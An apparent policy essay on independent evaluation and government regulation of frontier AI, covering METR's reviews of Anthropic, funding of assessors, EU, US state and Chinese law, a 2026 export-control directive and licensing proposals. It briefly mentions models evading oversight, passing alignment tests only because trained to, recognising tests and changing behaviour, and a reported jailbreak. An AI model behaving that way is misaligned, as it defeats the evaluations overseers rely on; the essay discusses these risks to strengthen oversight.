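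The difference matters because Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is a doubling of the pace. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes her as saying that, on her reading of the later study, the company has passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The public sentence may have been accurate, but it made the threshold look further away than the private report did, and only someone who had read both could notice this.

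Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that the details are commercially valuable and that publishing them would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR is worried about. This is a serious argument, but Anthropic could keep the details secret and still let a second assessor, such as AISI, examine the same evidence and state whether it agrees.

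### Who chooses, who pays and who publishes

Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part of this fairly well. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR is funded by donations and takes no pay for its evaluations, but AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them, which it also uses for its research and engineering. A developer that disliked a report could end both, and although METR would survive, it would lose the access that makes its assessments valuable.

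Anthropic announced the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator in September, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it would gain little from finding a popular model unsafe. It may still do good work, since a consulting firm that overlooked a disaster would lose clients, and few research groups have its experience of how companies use AI. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to pay for independent evaluation.

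Large developers could all pay into a common fund, which a separate body would use to hire and assign assessors. This would prevent developers from picking a lenient assessor or dropping a strict one. But they would still control access to their systems unless the law required them to grant it.

The right to publish matters as much as the money. For the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, Anthropic could veto publication and redact anything it liked. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. For the November study, METR had more freedom to state its conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the best evidence, probably because the study drew on far more sensitive data. A deeper review can therefore leave the public with less to check. Even an unused veto can do harm, because assessors who know that a company can block their report may soften it before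 anyone asks them to.

### Laws that require an audit

So far, most outside assessments happen only if the developer invites them. Illinois' SB 315 would require annual independent audits from 2028.

A yearly audit works well for checking procedures, such as whether the company ran the tests its policy requires and answered the objections, but it is too infrequent for deciding whether to release a particular model. Anthropic released at least five important models between February and November 2026, so an auditor who came every December would find most of them already in use and some already replaced.

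Two California bills from 2025 addressed who should be allowed to audit AI. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors, with rules on their conduct. SB 813 proposed that state-approved private bodies certify developers. An early version would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. That would give companies a strong reason to seek a certificate, but also a reason to choose the least demanding certifier, so the state would have to watch the certifiers closely.

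A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, has a similar design. Transformer reports that CAISI would license and oversee the organisations that audit models. Frontier developers would need a licensed auditor but wouldn't have to follow its recommendations. The representatives who drafted the bill haven't introduced it, and it has little chance of passing in the current Congress.

### Advice or a veto

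If an outside assessor can only advise, the developer can release a model even after the assessor finds a serious fault. The developer bears only part of the harm, so there is a good case for giving someone outside the company the power to block the release. In his November essay, Amodei called for "rigorous, mandatory testing" by government agencies or third parties that they license, according to the Associated Press story carried by WPXI. He also wants to block the training or release of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

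The main reply is that nobody has agreed on what such an assessor should measure. Cotra (2026) worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that people talk about verifying and auditing before there is anything definite to verify. Developers don't make standardised safety claims that an outsider could confirm or refute. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and a good score on an alignment test may only mean that training taught the model to pass it.

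Without a reliable standard, a veto would mostly block safe models. Suppose an assessor reviews 200 models, 10 of them dangerous, and fails 70% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones. It would block 7 dangerous models and 19 safe ones.

| | Dangerous models stopped | Safe models stopped | Share of vetoes that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly fails 10% of safe models | 7 | 19 | 73% |
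| Wrongly fails 1% of safe models | 7 | about 2 | about 22% |

Nineteen needless delays may be acceptable if each of the seven dangerous models could have caused a catastrophe. If the models could have caused only ordinary faults, the delays would be hard to justify, and developers would soon press for the assessor's removal. A better standard doesn't stop additional dangerous models in this example, but it makes the veto much easier to defend.

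The assessor would also have to answer for its decisions. If METR could stop a release, a small charity could impose costs of hundreds of millions of dollars, and neither voters nor the developer could do much about a mistake. METR's researchers were unsure how to interpret the evidence on Anthropic's pace and disagreed on some points. That is normal in research, but a developer whose release was stopped over such a question would reasonably want written reasons, a deadline and someone to appeal to. A public authority can provide these more easily than a private group, or require them of the groups it licenses.

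Assessors could have a narrower veto now, on questions that already have clear answers. A developer couldn't release a frontier model until the assessor confirmed that it had received the agreed version for the agreed time, that the developer had run every test in its own policy, and that a named executive had answered each serious finding in writing. The assessor wouldn't have to judge whether the model was safe enough, and its mistakes would be easy to correct. This veto wouldn't stop a developer that answers every finding and releases the model anyway, which may be tolerable for a hosted model while the science improves. The case for a full veto is strongest for open weights, even with an imperfect standard, because nobody can recall them once they are released.

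## What governments can require or forbid

A government can give outside assessors a right of access that developers cannot withdraw, and it can stop a release that a developer wants. The table lists governments' main powers from mildest to strictest.

| Power | What the authority has to judge | Where it exists |
|---|---|---|
| Require disclosure | Whether the developer published what it had to | California and New York |
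| Require tests | Which tests are worth running | European Union |
| Delay a release | How much time testers or defenders need | United States, but only if the developer agrees |
| License a release | Whether the system is safe enough | China, for services open to the public |
| Recall a system | Whether the danger outweighs the loss to people who use it | European Union; the United States achieved much the same through export controls |

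A delay and a licence differ mainly in what happens when the agency does nothing. Suppose an agency can review ten models a year and developers submit fifteen. If the agency may hold each model for up to 30 days, the five it never reviews come out a month late. If each model needs a licence, those five stay off the market until the agency finds time to review them. With an understaffed agency, a licence is therefore safer for the public than a delay but makes customers wait longer.

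A recall is the harshest measure for customers, but it protects people only from future harm, and it can't retrieve published model weights.

### What existing laws require

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act against developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires the developer to test such a model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. Developers that sign it normally send the Commission a report on each model before putting it on the market, but they don't have to wait for approval.

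The Commission can also evaluate models itself. Under Article 93, it can then ask a developer to add safeguards, or to restrict, withdraw or recall its model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

The Act is weaker on internal deployment. Its recitals leave out models that a company uses for purely internal processes, as long as the processes aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A model that helps to build its successor might count as essential to a product, but the text doesn't settle this.

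California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, directly addresses developers' internal use of their models. Its full requirements apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework that covers the risk of a model evading oversight while in use inside the company. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger.

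Under SB 53, the state can't stop a release, but it can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is a small amount for a large company. If a month's delay cost a developer $50 million, the maximum fine for one violation would equal the cost of about 14 hours of delay. The developer also writes the framework it has to follow. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote an SB 53 compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and he takes this as a sign that a company will file one document for the law and use another "for real".

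New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's law, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would also have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor and the legislature dropped this ban when they agreed on the final text, so New York will require disclosure but won't decide which models can be released. Illinois has gone further with the audits covered in the previous section.

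China comes closest to licensing. Under its 2023 measures on generative AI, a company that offers the public a service able to influence opinion must carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities, who in practice expect both before launch. A 2024 technical standard sets out how to test the service. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. In tests using two other sets of questions, the model must refuse at least 95% of those it should refuse and no more than 5% of harmless ones.

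The standard is admirably specific, and it limits needless refusals, which Western laws do not. But its test questions mostly concern the content of answers, including political content. A model could pass and still be able to break into a company network. The measures also exclude systems that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, so they do little about internal deployment.

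### Washington in June 2026

No US federal law requires developers to test a frontier model or ask permission to release it. But the administration influenced several releases in 2026, mostly through negotiation.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The government would also help choose those partners. The framework covers only models with advanced cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models qualify using a classified benchmark. The order states that nothing in its section on the framework authorises a mandatory licence.

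Thirty days is generous compared with what most outside testers get, and it comes before even a limited release. But the framework doesn't cover biological weapons or loss of control. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that a developer may not know in advance whether its model meets a classified threshold, and that the public can't comment on the criteria as it usually can on federal standards. It makes sense to keep the hacking tests secret, because developers could train for them and attackers could learn from them. Those reasons don't justify keeping secret how many models the government has examined or how often it has asked for changes.

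Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the company received an export-control directive at 5:21 pm on 12 June. The directive came three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, and it required the company to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and its own foreign employees. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive didn't order a general shutdown. But according to Fortune (2026), Anthropic argued that it had to disable both models for everyone, presumably because it couldn't quickly tell which users were foreign.

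The letter gave no details of the danger. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that Amazon had told the government about a jailbreak that gave Fable the abilities of Mythos. Anthropic replied that the jailbreaks were "simple" and that other public models had similar weaknesses. Both accounts could be true, because the same simple trick does more harm on a more capable model. The danger depends on how much more an attacker gains by using it on Fable than on a weaker public model. Testers could have measured this in a few days, but no such comparison seems to be public. Independent testing would have been especially useful because Amazon sells models that compete with Anthropic's and has also invested heavily in Anthropic.

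The directive was also a poor fit for the danger. An American criminal could have used a jailbreak just as a foreign one could. A foreign engineer at an American hospital had no more reason to attack anyone than her colleagues. The department probably chose export controls because it already had them. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive an escalation in the use of such controls and advises developers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality.

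In late June, the department let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to organisations the government had approved. Around the same time, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. Because this was only a request, OpenAI had no order to challenge. It agreed, but said this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default".

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". According to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*, Anthropic agreed in return to do more to find security risks, to work with the government on security for future releases, and to report malicious activity involving its models. The department kept the right to bring the controls back.

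In practice, Anthropic had therefore needed approval less than a month after Trump signed an order that disclaimed licensing. This need for approval is legally compatible with the order, because the disclaimer limits only what its own section authorises and does not change export-control law.

| Decision | Evidence the public could see | Procedure | Possible appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-access framework, 2 June | None, because the benchmark is classified | The NSA director decides which models qualify | A developer can decline to take part |
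| Export controls, 12 June | A reported jailbreak, without test results | A letter with immediate effect | Negotiation, and very limited review by a court |
| Request on GPT-5.6, late June | A general reference to its advanced abilities | An informal request | None, though OpenAI could have refused |
| End of the controls, 30 June | A statement that the government had approved Fable 5 | Negotiation between the company and the department | None for customers |

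Courts could have done little about the June directive, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions made under it from the usual rules on public comment and judicial review. Congress had reasons for this when the typical case was a shipment of machine parts, but a directive against a hosted model may cut off millions of users overnight.

The government sometimes needs to act before it can prove its case. A law could permit emergency orders that expire after 14 days unless an independent panel renews them. The authority would have to show the developer its evidence within three days, in confidence if necessary. Under such a rule, Anthropic would have known what to repair by Monday evening, and the panel would have had to decide on renewal four days before the controls actually ended.

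The agencies finished the early-access framework in August but do not appear to have published it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people shouldn't have to accept high-stakes AI purely on faith in institutions. Without a published framework, the public has to trust the government as well as the developer.

### The September accord and the renamed testing centre

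On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Each company promises:

- controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and that keep them from hacking other systems;
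- an internal team that checks whether these controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who also checks them;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

This resembles what several of the companies already claimed to do. The board committee could still matter at a company that had none, because it would give auditors someone to report to besides the managers they are assessing. But each company chooses its own auditor, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord contains no common test method. The signatories also don't say what happens if an auditor reports a failure. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

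The administration hasn't said how it will check whether companies keep these promises. The obvious body to do so is the federal testing centre, CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the centre belongs to the Commerce Department and has no permanent head. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. ABC News puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, even lower than the figure Transformer gave.

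The centre's independence is also in doubt. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House. In November, ABC News wrote that staff had been asked to report informally to an office there. Critics fear that politicians or the industry could influence the centre's findings. Others hope that being closer to the president will bring it more attention and money. Both could happen, but the centre no longer publishes its assessments, so outsiders would struggle to notice if someone softened one.

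The centre is easy to confuse with the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* describes the force as a group of senior officials, led by director of national intelligence Jay Clayton, who coordinate federal policy. Its stated purpose is to keep America in the lead, and it doesn't appear to test models.

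### Proposals for a binding law

Congress has not yet given any agency the power to approve or block frontier models. The Great American AI Act, which provides for licensed auditors, was still a draft when Transformer described it, and there is no sign that Congress has passed it or the FRONTIER Act, another federal proposal. Democrats take control of both houses in January, and Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a newsletter on the industry. That bill would need either Trump's signature or enough votes in Congress to override his veto.

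In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues described licences for development and for wide deployment. Three years later, Amodei, who heads one of the companies that would need them, proposed a similar system in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, written after the June order. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a certain amount of training computation for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a model's release if the risk was unacceptable.

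In his November essay, Amodei extends this power to training and internal use. Parekh says this extension and the capability thresholds from the previous section together come close to "a license to train". That seems accurate, because under the first proposal a developer could go ahead after the tests unless the government objected, but under the second it would have to wait until it had met the standard, even if nobody saw an immediate danger.

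Amodei doesn't say what the thresholds should be. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he wants a qualified agency such as CAISSI to set them. To do this, CAISSI would need far more staff and a legal basis for refusing instructions from the White House.

The most unusual proposal would turn Anthropic's 14-day rule into a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. The wait would apply only to a model much more capable than the one before it, and the law would need to define "much more capable" carefully. Suppose it means at least 20% better by some agreed measure. Without ever waiting, a developer could train four models in a row, each 10% better than the last, and end up with one 46% better than the model it started from. The law could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that went through a full waiting period.

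Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. This conflicts with the administration's policy. Ropes & Gray report that Trump directed federal agencies in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws, and that the White House asked Congress in March for a single national standard. A single standard would spare developers from following fifty sets of rules, but if Congress replaced SB 53 with something weaker, the public could lose its main legal source of information about internal use. Amodei adds that even a company that complies with the new law should be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. Without that liability, a developer would have little reason to fix a danger that the tests didn't cover.

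Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, writes that Amodei's proposals have been received coolly outside Anthropic. Some critics want much more. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Representative Greg Casar promotes a bill, written with Senator Bernie Sanders, that would permanently ban AI too powerful for people to control. Mowshowitz likes most of the principles but doubts that they would have "teeth". The main developers already test their models and hire outside testers, so a law that only requires testing would change little. He also can't see how to specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game. A law would have more effect if it stated which test results stop a release and who can demand that a test be repeated.

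### Aircraft and medicines as models

Amodei compares his proposal to the work of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States. Anderljung and colleagues had already made similar comparisons with drugs and experimental aircraft. In both industries, the maker has to show that a product is safe enough before selling it widely, and specialists outside the company review the evidence.

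The gradual exposure used in drug trials transfers well to AI. A new drug typically goes to between 20 and 100 people in the first phase, several hundred in the second, and as many as 3,000 in the third. The company needs permission to begin, and it sets out beforehand what it will measure. An AI developer could similarly release a system to staff and then to selected customers, with an authority checking the plan for each stage. Aviation's accident reporting and the power to ground a whole fleet also transfer to AI. The FAA can ground a fleet because it knows who operates each aircraft, and a developer similarly knows where its hosted model runs.

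The way aircraft engineers prove safety is harder to copy for AI. In large passenger aircraft, a failure that would cause a crash should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, testing this directly would take 3 billion hours without such a failure. Engineers instead test the parts and calculate how often they would fail together. If three independent hydraulic systems each fail once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. This works because engineers understand how the parts fail and can keep them separate. Nobody can yet divide a model's behaviour into parts with known failure rates, and one disguise may get past several safeguards at once.

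Researchers can test a drug without fully understanding it, and doctors used some drugs for decades before they knew how they worked. But a trial tests one drug for one condition, and a drug can't recognise the trial and change its behaviour, as an AI model might. Customers also use a general-purpose model for thousands of tasks, and criminals look for ways to misuse it. A licence would therefore have to name particular uses and privileges, so a model approved as a chatbot would need a new review before it could operate a power station.

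Reviews can also take too long. Amodei says drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process. If a new AI model replaces the old one every eight months, about ten generations would pass during a seven-year review. Even a 30-day review would take up an eighth of a model's life, so reviewers would have to start during training.

Aviation also shows the risk of relying on the industry's own specialists. The FAA had delegated much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing employees. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI authority would also be tempted to delegate, because the people who know a model best work for the company that wants to release it.

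### Objections

Power over releases may also let a government decide who gets the best tools. This happened in June, when federal officials approved the first users of GPT-5.6 and of the restored Mythos 5. Ropes & Gray warn that choosing trusted partners could give some companies preferential access to the most capable models. The government may also have other disputes with a developer. The AZB reports that the Pentagon had earlier labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the two disagreed over mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. There is no evidence that this dispute led to the June directive, but a secret procedure makes that hard to rule out.

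Developers also favour some customers, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing, so leaving the choice to them doesn't prevent favouritism. A law could let an authority judge the model and the safeguards but not pick individual customers. Where access has to stay limited, the authority could publish a general rule for who qualifies, such as any utility that serves more than a million people and meets the security requirements.

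Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, who objects that Amodei says nothing about how to keep the regulator in check. That isn't quite fair, since Amodei asks for safeguards against political favouritism and for a defined procedure, though he leaves the details open. Le Pogam also thinks companies with large legal teams would write the rules to keep others out. Amodei would limit the rules to frontier companies, which protects most start-ups but not one that is about to become a frontier company. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 4% for one at SB 53's threshold of $500 million. The state could reduce this gap by paying for the first review or giving newcomers free access to the testing tools.

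Governments also lack expertise. Amodei acknowledges that regulators often don't have the information to make complicated trade-offs, and that rules written in 2023 or 2024 might have missed the real dangers. He thinks the dangers are now clear enough to regulate. This is more convincing for cyberattacks than for loss of control, because nobody agrees on how to test for loss of control. Money would help with the staff shortage. If the six companies that signed the accord each paid a compulsory fee of $20 million a year, the centre would have $120 million, twelve times the budget ABC News reports. The state would have to collect the fee and pass it on, so that no company could threaten to withhold it.

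The objection that delay sacrifices benefits is harder to answer, because nobody sees the patient who would have recovered if a model had come out sooner. Amodei himself worries that drug regulators will hold up medicines that AI helps to discover. An AI licensing office would be similarly biased towards caution, as would an executive personally responsible for releases. Congress could limit the damage by setting deadlines and restricting the veto to a few catastrophic dangers. Developers and their customers would then deal with ordinary faults, such as flattery or poor arithmetic.

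Foreign developers may not wait either. In a passage Freedom Bunker summarises, Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A 90-day wait would delay each generation by less than 90 days, because work on the next model would continue during the wait. If it did add the full 90 days each time, it could use up a six-month lead in two generations. Amodei would also tighten controls on chip exports and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of data centres. The lead would stay the same if those measures slowed Chinese developers as much as the wait slowed American ones. Otherwise, Congress would have to decide how much of the lead to give up for safety.

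National law has less control over open-weight models published abroad. A government can forbid a company from selling a dangerous model in its market, but it can't stop criminals elsewhere from downloading the model. Once a foreign developer has published an equally capable model, blocking the release of a domestic one prevents little misuse. Rules on internal deployment are still useful, because they can prevent harm that the domestic model would do by itself inside its developer's network.

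The last alternative is to let companies manage the risk themselves. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that when the accord came out, the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them. Companies can change a safeguard overnight, without the years Congress may need to change a law.

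But the outsiders who would bear much of the harm have no part in a voluntary promise. Amodei argues that a single company that ignores the rules could endanger the public, even if the others are careful. A company can also drop a voluntary measure as quickly as it adopted it. Diario TI notes that he presents Anthropic's own recent steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. Congress could begin by turning the accord's four promises into legal duties, with a penalty for breaking them. The law would require little change from the six signatories if they are keeping their word, and it would also cover frontier developers that haven't signed.
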